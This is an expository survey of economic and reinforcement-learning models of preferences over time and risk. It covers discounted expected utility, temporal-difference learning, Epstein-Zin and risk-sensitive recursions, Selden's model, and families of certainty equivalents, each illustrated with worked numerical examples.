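# Formal models of intertemporal preferences for learned agents under risk

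## Discounted expected utility and learned agents

Intertemporal preferences under risk are an agent's rankings of outcomes that differ in timing and certainty. They involve trade-offs between a smaller good now and a larger one later, and between a safe outcome and a risky one that is better on average. Since the 1930s, economists have mostly modelled both trade-offs with a single formula, discounted expected utility. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, train their agents on a closely related formula. A known defect of discounted expected utility is that the same utility curve determines both trade-offs. Agents whose behaviour comes from training pose a further difficulty, because "what the agent prefers" may refer to the goal of the training, to something the agent has learned, or to what it does.

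Sargent and Stachurski's textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) begins with McCall's model of job search, in which an unemployed worker faces both trade-offs at once. In the two-period version, she has an offer today. She can accept it and earn that wage in both periods, or refuse it, live on unemployment compensation for one period and then get another offer. Suppose the compensation is 30, the next offer is equally likely to be 50 or 150, and she multiplies anything due next period by 0.9. If she cares only about the average amount of money, waiting is worth 30 + 0.9 × 100 = 120. Accepting a wage w is worth 1.9w, so she should take any offer above about 63.

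### One curve for two attitudes

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A worker with rent to pay may value a gamble at less than its average outcome. Expected utility theory allows for this with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. The value of the gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. When u flattens as outcomes grow, a loss of 50 takes away more utility than a gain of 50 adds, and the agent is risk averse. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent finds as good as the gamble, is then below its mean.

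For time there is the discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight on value one period later. Put the two together and the result is discounted expected utility:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t u(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption in period t and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. Backus, Routledge and Zin (2004) point out in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists* that behaviour over time and across uncertain events now depends only on β, the probabilities and u.

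The usual choice for u is the power form, $u(c) = c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, replaced by $\log c$ at γ = 1. The parameter γ measures risk aversion. (Papers on reinforcement learning usually write γ for the discount factor, which is β here throughout.) At γ = 0, utility equals the amount of money. At γ = 2, utility is −1/c, so an equal chance of 50 or 150 has expected utility −½(1/50 + 1/150) = −1/75. Its certainty equivalent is therefore 75, which is 25 below the mean of 100.

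Now take the risk away. The agent will get 50 this period and 150 the next, for sure, and does not discount. Total utility is −1/50 − 1/150 = −2/75, which is what a steady 75 in both periods would give. The same number comes out because probabilities and dates do the same job in the formula: each puts a weight on u. If the weights $w_i$ add up to one, the sure or steady amount that is as good as the outcomes $x_i$ is in both cases

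$$m = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, x_i^{1-\gamma}\Big)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

The weights are the probabilities in a gamble, but 1/(1+β) and β/(1+β) in a two-period path. With β = 0.9, this lowers the steady equivalent from 75 to about 73. Both cases use the same utility curve, so γ determines how much the agent dislikes both gambles and uneven paths. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures willingness to shift consumption between dates, equals 1/γ in this model.

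The job seeker's choices show how easily a dislike of uneven consumption over time can be mistaken for risk aversion. With γ = 2 she accepts any offer above about 42, while the money-minded worker held out for 63. If next period's gamble were replaced with a guaranteed 100, her threshold would rise only to about 45. Most of the drop from 63 therefore comes from her reluctance to live on 30 now in order to be better off later. An observer who saw only that she had accepted 50 could not tell which attitude explained her choice, and the model does not allow one to change without the other.

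Epstein, in *Behavior under risk*, calls this restriction unfortunate because attitudes to variation across possible events at a given date are conceptually distinct from attitudes to variation across dates when nothing is uncertain. People who dislike the first kind of variation may tend to dislike the second as well, perhaps because they dislike change in general, but nobody can test this empirical conjecture with a formula that assumes an exact numerical relation between the two attitudes. The restriction also interferes with a common kind of theoretical exercise. An economist who raises γ to study how greater risk aversion affects asset prices also makes everyone in the model less willing to move consumption between dates, and cannot tell which change produced the result.

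Numbers make the squeeze plainer. Sargent and Stachurski cite a meta-analysis that puts the average elasticity of intertemporal substitution in international studies at about 0.5, which under discounted expected utility forces γ = 2. Epstein takes from Kandel and Stambaugh the case of someone with 75,000 who faces an even chance of winning or losing 250. At γ = 2 this person would pay 0.83 to avoid the gamble. To get a payment of 12.48 one has to set γ at 30, and a person with γ = 30 would also exchange an undiscounted path of 50 then 150 for a steady 51, which is hard to believe of anybody. (Such a person would pay over 23,000 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 25,000, so there is trouble with the power form of expected utility even before time comes into it.)

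Applying an increasing, concave function h to the whole discounted sum before taking the expectation makes the agent more risk-averse while staying within expected utility. The agent then maximizes $\mathbb{E}\,h\big(\sum_t \beta^t u(c_t)\big)$. Sure paths keep their ranking because h is increasing, but gambles lose value. Epstein objects that the agent's attitude to risk then depends oddly on its past. Because discounting runs from the first date, consumption long ago carries more weight in the sum than consumption yesterday. So, except under one special form of h, a small change in consumption at the first date alters the agent's caution today more than the same change one period ago. He concludes that a useful separation of attitudes to risk and time requires abandoning expected utility. Epstein-Zin preferences, which give risk and time a parameter each, are the best-known way to do this.

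Whatever the choice of u, discounted expected utility also depends only on the chances of each outcome on each day, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Sargent and Stachurski imagine an employer who offers a new recruit two lifetime pay schemes. In the first, a single coin flip on the first day decides between $10,000 a day for ever and $1 a day for ever. In the second, the employer flips the coin every morning to set that day's pay. The chances on any given day are the same in both schemes, so discounted expected utility values them equally. Anyone who strictly prefers either scheme does not have preferences of this form.

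Sargent and Stachurski note that even Samuelson, who popularised the formula, thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that it holds. The formula has survived because it is easy to work with, especially when decisions are made in sequence.

### Markov decision processes and temporal-difference learning

The standard setting for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each date an agent observes a state x, chooses an action a from those available, and receives a reward r(x, a). The next state x′ then comes up with probability P(x, a, x′), which depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a policy at x is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it from there, and the optimal value function gives, for each state, the highest value that any policy can reach. Sargent and Stachurski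 prove that, with finitely many states and actions, this function is the only solution of the Bellman equation:

$$v(x) = \max_a \Big\{ r(x,a) + \beta \sum_{x'} v(x')\,P(x,a,x') \Big\}$$

The equation reduces an endless problem to two periods, now and everything after. One can solve it by starting from any guess for v, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess and repeating. This works because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most β. An agent that then picks the maximising action in every state follows an optimal policy. The job seeker's calculation applied the equation to a small case, in which the value of refusing was today's compensation plus 0.9 times the expected value of tomorrow's situation.

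In an economic model the reward is usually the utility of consumption, u(c), so the reward already includes the curvature. Reinforcement learning has no separate utility function. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards, and the system's designer decides what the rewards are. If the reward is the wage itself, the objective is neutral towards risk in money. If the reward is −1/c, the objective has γ = 2 for both time and risk. In both cases the objective is neutral towards risk in reward, because future value enters as a plain average.

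To use the Bellman equation directly one must know P, and a learning agent typically does not. Temporal-difference learning gets round this by using experience in place of the probabilities. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) for each state, and when it moves from s to s′ and receives reward r it makes the change

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \beta V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the step size. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. Sutton traces the best-known early use of the idea to Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which adjusted its evaluation of each position in the light of the next one.

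In the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* of *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) explain the method with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a truck and expects to need another 10. His new estimate for the drive from the highway exit is 20 minutes, so the error is 5, and with α = ½ and no discounting he immediately raises the estimate for the exit from 15 to 17.5. A method that uses only the final outcome could not correct the estimate until he got home, 23 minutes after leaving the highway.

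This rule adjusts V(s) in proportion to the error, so errors of +10 and −10 cancel. The estimates therefore stop drifting only when V(s) equals the average of r + βV(s′), which is the discounted expected value of the policy the agent is following. A state that leads to a final reward of 50 or 150 with equal probability ends up with a value near 100. Rules that treat positive and negative errors differently settle on different values, and some can produce the recursive preferences discussed later.

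### Objective, learned values and choices

A claim that a trained agent is risk averse or patient may be about its training objective (the quantity that training is meant to increase), its learned value function (the estimates the agent has arrived at), or the β and γ that an economist would infer from its choices. These agree for an ideal agent that solves the Bellman equation exactly, so economists seldom need to distinguish them, but training does not guarantee that they agree.

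Learned values can differ from the objective for several reasons. Sutton and Barto stress that the target of a temporal-difference update is an estimate, because it uses one sampled outcome instead of an average and the current estimate of the next state's value instead of the true value. The learned values also describe the policy the agent followed in training, which may not be the best one. A table with one entry per state is practical only for small problems. *Learning the Target Network in Function Space* (2024) explains that in large problems, researchers approximate the value function with a set of parameters. States then share parameters, so correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others.

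State values also do not fully determine an agent's choices. To choose an action from them, the agent needs some way to work out where each action leads and what reward it brings, and many agents choose at random some of the time to explore. Very different values can also produce the same behaviour. For example, adding 1,000 to the estimated value of every state does not change the ranking of actions, so an observer cannot infer the values from choices alone.

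An agent with a risk-neutral objective can still learn values and make choices that look risk averse. Suppose an agent trained to maximise expected reward can take a sure 90 or a gamble that pays 50 or 150 with equal chances. It starts with a correct estimate of 100 for the gamble and a step size of ½. It tries the gamble once and gets 50, so the estimate drops to 100 + ½(50 − 100) = 75. From then on it takes the 90, and if it never explores, the mistake is permanent. An economist who watched it would call it risk averse, and its estimate of 75 is exactly the certainty equivalent of a person with γ = 2. But the agent's estimate is low only because of one unlucky draw. Making the agent try the gamble many more times would distinguish the two cases, because its estimate would then move about an average of 100, while the person with γ = 2 would still value the gamble at 75 however often she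 played.

Some systems have no learned value function. Policy-based methods, which Murphy covers in a separate chapter, directly adjust the rule for choosing actions. A language model in its first stage of training learns to predict text, and this objective has no discount factor and no reward for the outcomes of the model's decisions. If such a model later answers questions about money now and money later as though it had a β and a γ, those numbers summarise its answers, but showing that they correspond to anything inside the model or in its training requires separate evidence.

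## Recursive utility: separate functions for time and for risk

The Bellman equation of discounted expected utility handles the future in two steps. It averages tomorrow's possible values, then multiplies the average by β and adds it to today's utility. Recursive utility keeps the two steps but allows other functions in each. A certainty equivalent μ turns tomorrow's uncertain value into one sure number, and a time aggregator W combines that number with today's consumption:

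$$V_t = W\big(c_t,\ \mu(V_{t+1})\big)$$

Economists arrived at this formula in stages, beginning with W in a world without risk.

### Koopmans's time aggregator

In 1960 Koopmans identified which rankings of riskless consumption paths have a recursive form. Backus and colleagues set out his three conditions. The agent's ranking of consumption paths from today onward does not depend on past consumption. Its ranking of today's bundles of goods does not depend on later consumption, so a dinner booked for next week does not affect whether it prefers tea to coffee today. It uses the same ranking at every date. Under these conditions $V_t = W(u(c_t), V_{t+1})$, where $u$ condenses the period's goods into one number.

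Discounted utility is the case W = u + βV. Koopmans's form also allows patience to vary with the standard of living, as in Uzawa's aggregator W = u + β(u)V, where the discount factor depends on current utility. Many economists assume that it falls as utility rises, so that better-off agents are less patient. In the textbook growth model with a constant β, the long-run capital stock does not depend on u, and an increase in government purchases lowers private consumption one for one. If β instead falls as utility rises, the purchases first make people worse off and therefore more patient. They then build up more capital, and in the long run consumption falls by less than the purchases.

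Without risk, only the order of the values V matters. Replacing every V with its logarithm and adjusting W to match would not change how the agent ranks paths. Under risk, the agent averages V over possible futures, and that average depends on the distances between the values. The scale used to average V therefore determines the agent's attitude to risk.

### Temporal lotteries

Suppose someone will consume 100 today, 100 tomorrow and either 50 or 150 the day after, depending on a coin toss. The coin may be tossed tonight or on the last day. Each consumption path has the same probability either way, so an expected utility maximiser is indifferent to the timing. In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, Kreps and Porteus (1978) distinguished the two cases by defining preferences over temporal lotteries, which are probability trees with dates attached. On the last day,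 a temporal lottery is an ordinary gamble over payoffs. On the day before, it is a gamble whose prizes are pairs, each with a payoff that day and a last-day gamble, and so on back to the start.

Their axioms are mostly those of expected utility, applied separately at each date. At each date the agent has a transitive ranking of all temporal lotteries that start then, and very small changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference. If it prefers lottery A to lottery B, it also prefers a coin flip at that date between A and any third lottery C to the same flip between B and C. A further axiom connects the dates. With the same payoff today, the agent prefers facing A tomorrow to facing B tomorrow if and only if it will prefer A to B when tomorrow comes.

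The list contains no axiom that equates a coin flipped today with the same coin flipped tomorrow. Ordinary expected utility assumes they are equivalent when it multiplies probabilities along the branches of a tree and keeps only the products. Epstein identifies this indifference to timing as the property that recursive utility drops.

From the axioms it follows that value has the form

$$U_t = \hat W\big(c_t,\ \mathbb{E}_t U_{t+1}\big)$$

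with $\hat W$ increasing in its second argument. If $\hat W$ is also linear in that argument, the agent is back to expected utility. The formula seems to have no certainty equivalent in it, only a plain average, but this is a matter of scale. Write U = h(V) for some increasing function h, and the same preferences become

$$V_t = W\big(c_t,\ h^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_t h(V_{t+1}))\big)$$

where the second argument is the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value for an expected utility maximiser with utility function h. With h(V) = −1/V, for instance, it is the certainty equivalent for γ = 2. A year later, Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, extended these preferences from lotteries to strategies, for decision problems with a finite number of steps.

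### The Epstein-Zin recursion

In 1989 Epstein and Zin extended the model to an infinite horizon and allowed certainty equivalents that do not come from expected utility. Their agent judges the future with the same V at every date, regardless of what it consumed in the past or what could have happened but did not. Epstein concedes that disappointment or relief about outcomes that did not occur is not irrational, but he rules out their influence to get sharper predictions and a model that people can solve. The model also excludes habits. Backus and colleagues point out that if the pleasure of today's consumption depends on yesterday's, the modeller has to add the habit to the agent's current state.

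The version in common use has a power function for each step:

$$V_t = \Big[(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\,1-\rho} + \beta\,\mu_t^{\,1-\rho}\Big]^{1/(1-\rho)}, \qquad \mu_t = \Big(\mathbb{E}_t\big[V_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma}\big]\Big)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $c_t$ is today's consumption and $V_{t+1}$ is the value of everything from tomorrow on, which the agent does not yet know. $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the expected value given what the agent knows today, and $\mu_t$ is the certainty equivalent of $V_{t+1}$. The discount factor β is the weight on the future, and 1 − β is the weight on the present. Because the weights add up to one, consuming 100 in every period forever has a value of 100, so V is in units of consumption. Doubling consumption at every date and in every event doubles V. When ρ or γ equals 1, logarithms replace powers.

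The parameter γ sets how far μ lies below the mean. Epstein interprets it as the agent's relative risk aversion towards gambles over wealth that pay out before its next consumption decision. An agent with γ = 2 would accept a sure cut of a quarter in its wealth to avoid an even chance of losing or gaining half.

The parameter ρ concerns the balance between today and tomorrow's μ. Differentiating the recursion shows that one more unit of consumption today is worth as much as

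$$\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\Big(\frac{\mu_t}{c_t}\Big)^{\rho}$$

more units of μ. If the terms on which the agent can trade present for future change by 1 per cent, it therefore changes the ratio of μ to c by about 1/ρ per cent, and 1/ρ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. With ρ = 0.5 the response is 2 per cent. With ρ = 2 it is half of 1 per cent.

Take an agent with β = 0.5 who consumes 100 today. Tomorrow a coin will decide whether it consumes 50 or 150 in every period from then on, so tomorrow's value is either 50 or 150. With γ = 2, this gamble has the familiar certainty equivalent μ = 75, and it remains to combine 100 today with 75 tomorrow. At ρ = 0.5 the value is (½√100 + ½√75)², or about 87.1. At ρ = 2 it is 1/(½·1/100 + ½·1/75), or about 85.7. The second agent is worse off because it has a stronger dislike of the drop from 100 to 75. Both attach the same sure value to the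 coin. Changing γ has the opposite effect:

| γ | μ | V at ρ = 0.5 | V at ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 75 | 87.1 | 85.7 |
| 5 | 59.3 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 70.1 |

The agent becomes more cautious down each column, but its ranking of sure paths stays the same. If a guaranteed 75 tomorrow replaced the coin, the values would be 87.1 and 85.7 in every row. As Epstein states, the separation holds for any W and μ, not only for power functions. W alone determines how the agent ranks sure paths. Replacing μ with a certainty equivalent that is lower for some gambles and higher for none makes the agent more risk averse.

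Only two of the ten combinations in the table belong to discounted expected utility, the ones where γ and ρ are equal. In that case the outer power in μ cancels against the power that W applies to it, which leaves

$$V_t^{\,1-\gamma} = (1-\beta)\,c_t^{\,1-\gamma} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[V_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma}\big]$$

Dividing by (1 − β)(1 − γ) turns this into today's power utility plus β times the expectation of the same quantity tomorrow. Substituting forward repeatedly gives back the expected discounted sum.

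In the earlier example, discounted expected utility also implied that a person with γ = 30 would give up a sure path of 50 then 150 for a steady 51. The Epstein-Zin model can keep γ at 30 and set ρ = 2, in line with the average estimate of the elasticity. The person then requires a steady 75, which is more believable. Separating the parameters does not help with this person's extreme aversion to large gambles, which comes from the power form of μ. Removing that aversion requires a different certainty equivalent.

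The order of the two steps matters. It might seem as natural to combine today's 100 with each of tomorrow's outcomes first and to take the certainty equivalent afterwards. At ρ = 0.5 the two branches would then be worth 72.9 and 123.7, and their certainty equivalent at γ = 2 is 91.7, not 87.1. At ρ = 2, where the two parameters are equal, both orders give 85.7. Backus and colleagues warn that the reversed order leads to plans that the agent will later want to change, unless the preferences reduce to discounted expected utility. (The same gap explains why an Epstein-Zin agent with γ above ρ prefers to learn early how the coin fell.)

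The recursion can also rank the two pay schemes that discounted expected utility values equally. Let the daily pay be 50 or 150, with β = 0.5 and γ = 2 as before. If a single coin flip on the first morning fixes the pay for life, the scheme is worth 75 before the flip, whatever ρ is. If the employer flips the coin every morning, a bad flip lowers only that day's pay. The recruit's position before each flip is always the same, so its value m is the certainty equivalent of W(50, m) and W(150, m). At ρ = 2 the solution is again 75, but at ρ = 0.5 it is about 83.4, so this recruit strictly prefers the daily flip.

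An observer may be unable to recover both parameters in the formula. Backus and colleagues consider an investor whose returns follow the same distribution every period, independently of the past. The investor consumes a constant share b of its wealth, and b satisfies $(1-b)^{\rho} = \beta\, m^{1-\rho}$, where m is the certainty equivalent of the return on one unit of wealth. If b is 5 per cent and m is 1.03, then ρ = 0.5 with β = 0.960 and ρ = 2 with β = 0.930 both fit the behaviour perfectly. To tell them apart, the observer would have to watch the investor in periods with different amounts of risk.

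### Value without a last period

One can compute V by working backwards from a final date. Without a final date, the recursion defines V in terms of itself and may have no solution, as in Sargent and Stachurski's example v = v + 1. They prove that the Epstein-Zin recursion has exactly one positive solution if β is below 1, there are finitely many states, consumption is positive in each of them, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Repeated substitution converges to this solution from any positive starting guess, so the value of a long but finite life hardly depends on what one assumes about its end.

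The proof for discounted expected utility relies on each iteration shrinking the largest error by the factor β. That argument does not carry over to the Epstein-Zin recursion, because for some values of γ and ρ its right-hand side becomes infinitely steep near zero, and small errors there can grow. Sargent and Stachurski instead work with $V^{1-\gamma}$ in place of V. On that scale the certainty equivalent is a plain average and all the curvature is in one outer function, whose shape is simple enough to guarantee a single solution.

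Then there is the question of how to choose. In the notation of Markov decision processes, with c(x, a) for the consumption that action a brings in state x, the Bellman equation becomes

$$v(x) = \max_a \Big\{(1-\beta)\,c(x,a)^{1-\rho} + \beta\Big[\sum_{x'} v(x')^{1-\gamma}P(x,a,x')\Big]^{\frac{1-\rho}{1-\gamma}}\Big\}^{\frac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

Ren and Stachurski (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, observe that economists had largely settled whether V exists for the usual recursive models, but not how to maximise it. They prove that, for a broad range of parameters, the equation for V has a single solution, iterating from a guess converges to it, and an optimal policy exists and takes the maximising action in each state. Their proof relies on convexity instead of shrinking errors, since the maximum of several convex functions is convex. Most of dynamic programming therefore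 still applies. But when γ and ρ differ, lifetime value is no longer an expected sum over dates, so averaging total discounted rewards over many simulated lives does not give the value of a policy.

### Risk-sensitive preferences

A close relative of the Epstein-Zin model leaves the addition over time alone and changes only the average. Control engineers developed it in the 1970s, and Hansen and Sargent brought it into economics. Value is

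$$V_t = u(c_t) - \frac{\beta}{\theta}\,\log \mathbb{E}_t\big[e^{-\theta V_{t+1}}\big]$$

where a positive θ measures aversion to risk in future value. As θ approaches zero, the logarithm and the exponential undo each other and the formula becomes discounted expected utility. If $V_{t+1}$ has a normal distribution, the certainty equivalent is simply its mean minus θ/2 times its variance. For an even chance of 50 or 150 it is 88.0 at θ = 0.01 and 63.7 at θ = 0.05.

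A small control problem shows how the change affects behaviour. A controller starts one unit away from a target and can push towards it, but random noise with a variance of 1 disturbs the result. The cost is the square of the push plus the square of the remaining distance. A controller that minimises expected cost pushes by ½, with or without the noise. With the exponential certainty equivalent and θ = 0.25, caution raises the best push to ⅔. When θ is 0.5 or more, the certainty equivalent is minus infinity whatever the controller does, so the objective no longer distinguishes good actions from bad.

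Backus and colleagues show that a risk-neutral controller that allows for errors in its model of the world can make the same choice. It chooses its push as if an opponent will shift the outcome in the most harmful direction, with the opponent facing a penalty that rises with the size of the shift. With a suitable penalty, the best push is again ⅔, so someone who sees only the push cannot tell whether the controller is averse to risk or guarding against a wrong model.

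Risk-sensitive preferences keep time consistency and are easier to handle than the Epstein-Zin form. Sargent and Stachurski prove that, with these preferences, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most β. Changing θ also leaves the ranking of sure paths unchanged. However, the effect of θ depends on the units of u. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the agent's choices just as multiplying θ by ten would, whereas a change of units does not affect an Epstein-Zin agent's choices.

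Nor is θ the whole of the agent's risk aversion, because the curvature of u still contributes its share. The case u(c) = log c makes this explicit. There the model coincides with Epstein-Zin preferences at ρ = 1, and matching the two formulas gives

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\theta}{1-\beta}$$

The 1 comes from the logarithm and the rest from θ.

### Selden's ordinal certainty equivalents

Selden proposed another way to separate the two attitudes in 1978, and extended it to many periods with Stux in the same year. His agent replaces the gamble at each future date with a sure amount of consumption, then adds up the utilities of these amounts as if there were no risk:

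$$U = u(c_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\beta^{t-1}u(\hat c_t), \qquad \hat c_t = h^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_1 h(c_t)\big)$$

In Selden's model, the function u represents preferences over time and h represents preferences over risk, and each can be chosen independently of the other. Epstein calls this approach a "seemingly natural algorithm". Selden's agent takes a separate certainty equivalent for consumption at each date, as seen from today, whereas an Epstein-Zin agent takes the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value, which includes all later periods.

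This leaves the results in the worked example at 87.1 and 85.7, since each future date's gamble is worth 75 with power functions for u and h and γ = 2. It does change the comparison between the recruit's two pay schemes. Each day's chances are the same under both schemes, so Selden's agent values every day at 75 and is indifferent between the schemes at any ρ. The agent also does not care when it learns the outcome of a coin toss, because the timing of the news does not change any day's chances.

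The weakness is that a plan that looked best on the first day may no longer look best on the second. On the first day, the agent treats the last day's consumption as a single gamble that covers both a good and a bad second day. By the second day, one of those possibilities has been ruled out, and the agent recomputes its certainty equivalents from the outcomes that remain.

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, describe choosing between these models as choosing among three attractive properties, since no standard model has all three. They cite a result of Kreps and Porteus to explain why. A recursive agent who never cares about the timing of news must be an expected utility maximiser, so a single curve again describes its attitudes to both time and risk.

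| Model | Time consistent? | Can risk aversion vary on its own? | Indifferent to the timing of news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted expected utility | yes | no | yes |
| Epstein-Zin | yes | yes | only if γ = ρ |
| Risk-sensitive | yes | yes, through θ | only in the limit θ → 0 |
| Selden | not in general | yes | yes |

Kubler and colleagues would dispute the second "yes" for Epstein-Zin. The agent's taste for early or late news depends on which of γ and ρ is larger, so fixing that taste in advance restricts the pair. This idea of separation is stricter than Epstein's, which requires only that risk aversion can change without changing the ranking of sure paths.

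They also show that the models sometimes lead to the same choices in practice. Suppose an investor has power functions for both time and risk, and the certainty equivalent return on its best portfolio is the same in every possible situation at a given date. Then it saves the same fraction of its wealth whether the last period went well or badly, and it has no reason to revise its plan when news arrives. Under this condition Selden's investor is time consistent and makes the same choices as the Epstein-Zin investor, although the two would still choose differently if offered early or late news.

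The condition is strong, and when it fails, Selden's investor incurs a loss by revising its plans. Kubler and colleagues estimate this loss using a published model of asset returns and a relative risk aversion of 10. They find that it is surprisingly small for elasticities of substitution up to 0.5, about 1 per cent for elasticities between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4 per cent at 1.5. These figures come from a simple process in which returns have only two possible states, and they leave open how large the losses would be in richer models of asset prices.

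## Certainty equivalents and their normalisation

Sargent and Stachurski require only two properties of the certainty equivalent μ in a recursion. The first is monotonicity, which means that if gamble A pays at least as much as gamble B whatever happens, A's certainty equivalent is at least as high as B's. The second is normalisation, which means that the certainty equivalent of a sure amount k is k itself. Together, these properties imply that μ always lies between the worst and the best outcome.

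These conditions are weak, but they exclude some familiar measures. The mean minus half the variance is normalised, because a sure amount has no variance, but it is not monotone. It values an equal chance of 0 or 10 at 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, so an agent that used it would pay 7 to get rid of a gamble whose worst outcome is 0. Nine tenths of the mean is monotone but not normalised, because it values a sure 100 at 90.

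Many functions still qualify, and so does the average of any two of them. The main families are easier to compare when applied to the same gamble, an equal chance of 50 or 150.

### Power and exponential forms

Epstein-Zin and risk-sensitive preferences use the two main certainty equivalents from expected utility. With the power form at γ = 2, the gamble is worth 75. With the exponential (or entropic) form, $\mu(X) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]$, it is worth 88.0 at θ = 0.01.

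In both forms, the cost of a small risk grows with the square of the stake. Someone with γ = 2 who has 100 would pay 0.01 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 1. With 50 at stake they would pay 25, which is 2,500 times as much for a stake 50 times as large. This is why the person with 75,000 and a γ of 30 paid a plausible sum to avoid a bet of 250 but an absurd one to avoid a bet of 25,000.

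### Disappointment aversion and the betweenness class

Gul's model of disappointment aversion gives extra weight to outcomes below the certainty equivalent. In its simplest version, μ is the number that solves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\mu,\,0)\big] = (1+\delta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu-X,\,0)\big]$$

where δ measures the dislike of disappointment. At δ = 1, the gamble is worth 83.3. The good outcome is 66.7 above that, the bad one is 33.3 below, and the shortfall counts double. The equation has μ on both sides because the agent has to know the certainty equivalent before it can tell which outcomes disappoint. One can also add a power function to the model, and with γ = 2 the value falls to 64.3.

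In this simplest version, a person would pay the fraction δ/(2 + δ) of the stake to avoid an even bet, whatever the size of the stake. Backus and colleagues call this first-order risk aversion. It resolves the problem in the example of the person who has 75,000. If δ is about 0.105, they still pay 12.48 to avoid the bet of 250, but only 1,248 to avoid the bet of 25,000.

The same mechanism affects investment. Backus and colleagues consider an investor who can earn a safe 1 per cent or buy a risky asset that is equally likely to lose 10 per cent or gain 24 per cent. With power utility and γ = 0.5, the investor borrows to hold 4.8 times its wealth in the risky asset. Adding disappointment aversion with δ = 0.5 reduces this to 2.1 times.

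Chew and Dekel generalised the idea of a reference point at which gains and losses balance. In their class, μ solves

$$\mu = \sum_i p_i\,M(x_i,\mu), \qquad M(m,m)=m$$

for some function M that increases in the outcome $x_i$. The condition on M is normalisation again. Since the right-hand side is a plain average over the probabilities, two gambles with the same μ can be mixed in any proportion without changing it. This property is called betweenness. Expected utility requires more, namely that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which of them the agent prefers.

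Weighted utility, another member of the class, adjusts the probabilities by a function of the outcomes. If each probability is divided by the square root of its outcome and the results are scaled to sum to one, the outcome of 50 has a weight of 0.634 and the gamble is worth 86.6. This model can be hard to distinguish from expected utility. Backus and colleagues show that when consumption has a log-normal distribution, weighted utility implies the same risk premium as expected utility with a different γ. Disappointment aversion is easier to distinguish because its premium for small risks is large relative to its premium for big ones.

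### Rank-dependent weights

A rank-dependent agent sorts the outcomes from worst to best and applies an increasing function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, to the cumulative probabilities. Each outcome's weight is how much g rises at that outcome. With g(p) = √p, the worse outcome gets a weight of √0.5 = 0.707 and the better one gets the remaining 0.293, so the gamble of 50 or 150 is worth 79.3. The agent is risk averse even though its utility is linear, because a concave g shifts weight towards bad outcomes.

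Betweenness fails here. The agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 79.3, but values a coin toss between them at only 74.1. The coin toss pays 50, 79.3 or 150 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the agent gives these outcomes weights of 0.5, 0.366 and 0.134. A disappointment-averse agent who values the gamble at 83.3 would also value a coin toss between the gamble and a sure 83.3 at 83.3.

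Backus and colleagues point out that rank-dependent preferences are harder to estimate than those in the betweenness class. In the betweenness class, the conditions for a best choice require certain averages to be zero, so a researcher can estimate the parameters by setting the matching sample averages to zero. This does not work for rank-dependent preferences, and the researcher may have to simulate choices under many parameter values until the simulated choices resemble the data.

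### Optimised certainty equivalents

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, survey a family that Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced. The agent takes a sure amount η out of the gamble now and evaluates what is left with a concave function φ. The optimised certainty equivalent is the value of the best split:

$$\mu(X) = \sup_{\eta}\ \big\{\eta + \mathbb{E}\,\varphi(X-\eta)\big\}$$

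The function φ is nondecreasing, with φ(0) = 0 and φ(t) ≤ t for all t. The last two properties ensure normalisation, meaning that a sure payoff k has certainty equivalent k. Choosing η = k gives k + φ(0) = k, and no other choice gives more because η + φ(k − η) ≤ η + (k − η) = k.

The best-known member is conditional value at risk, the average of the worst share τ of outcomes. Finance papers usually report it as a loss, with the sign reversed. Here φ(t) is t/τ for negative t and zero otherwise. With τ = 0.75, the outcome of 50 makes up two thirds of that worst share and the outcome of 150 makes up the rest, so the gamble is worth 83.3. With τ = 0.5 it is worth 50. Outcomes outside the worst share have no effect, so a 5 per cent chance of a prize, with nothing otherwise, is worth zero at any τ up to 0.95, however large the prize.

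The exponential form also belongs to this family, with φ(t) = (1 − e^(−θt))/θ. If φ(t) is t − t²/2 up to t = 1 and flat after that, the result is the mean minus half the variance, provided that no outcome is more than 1 above the mean. The flat part restores monotonicity where the mean-variance formula lacks it. The equal chance of 0 or 10, which that formula valued at −7.5, is now worth 0.5.

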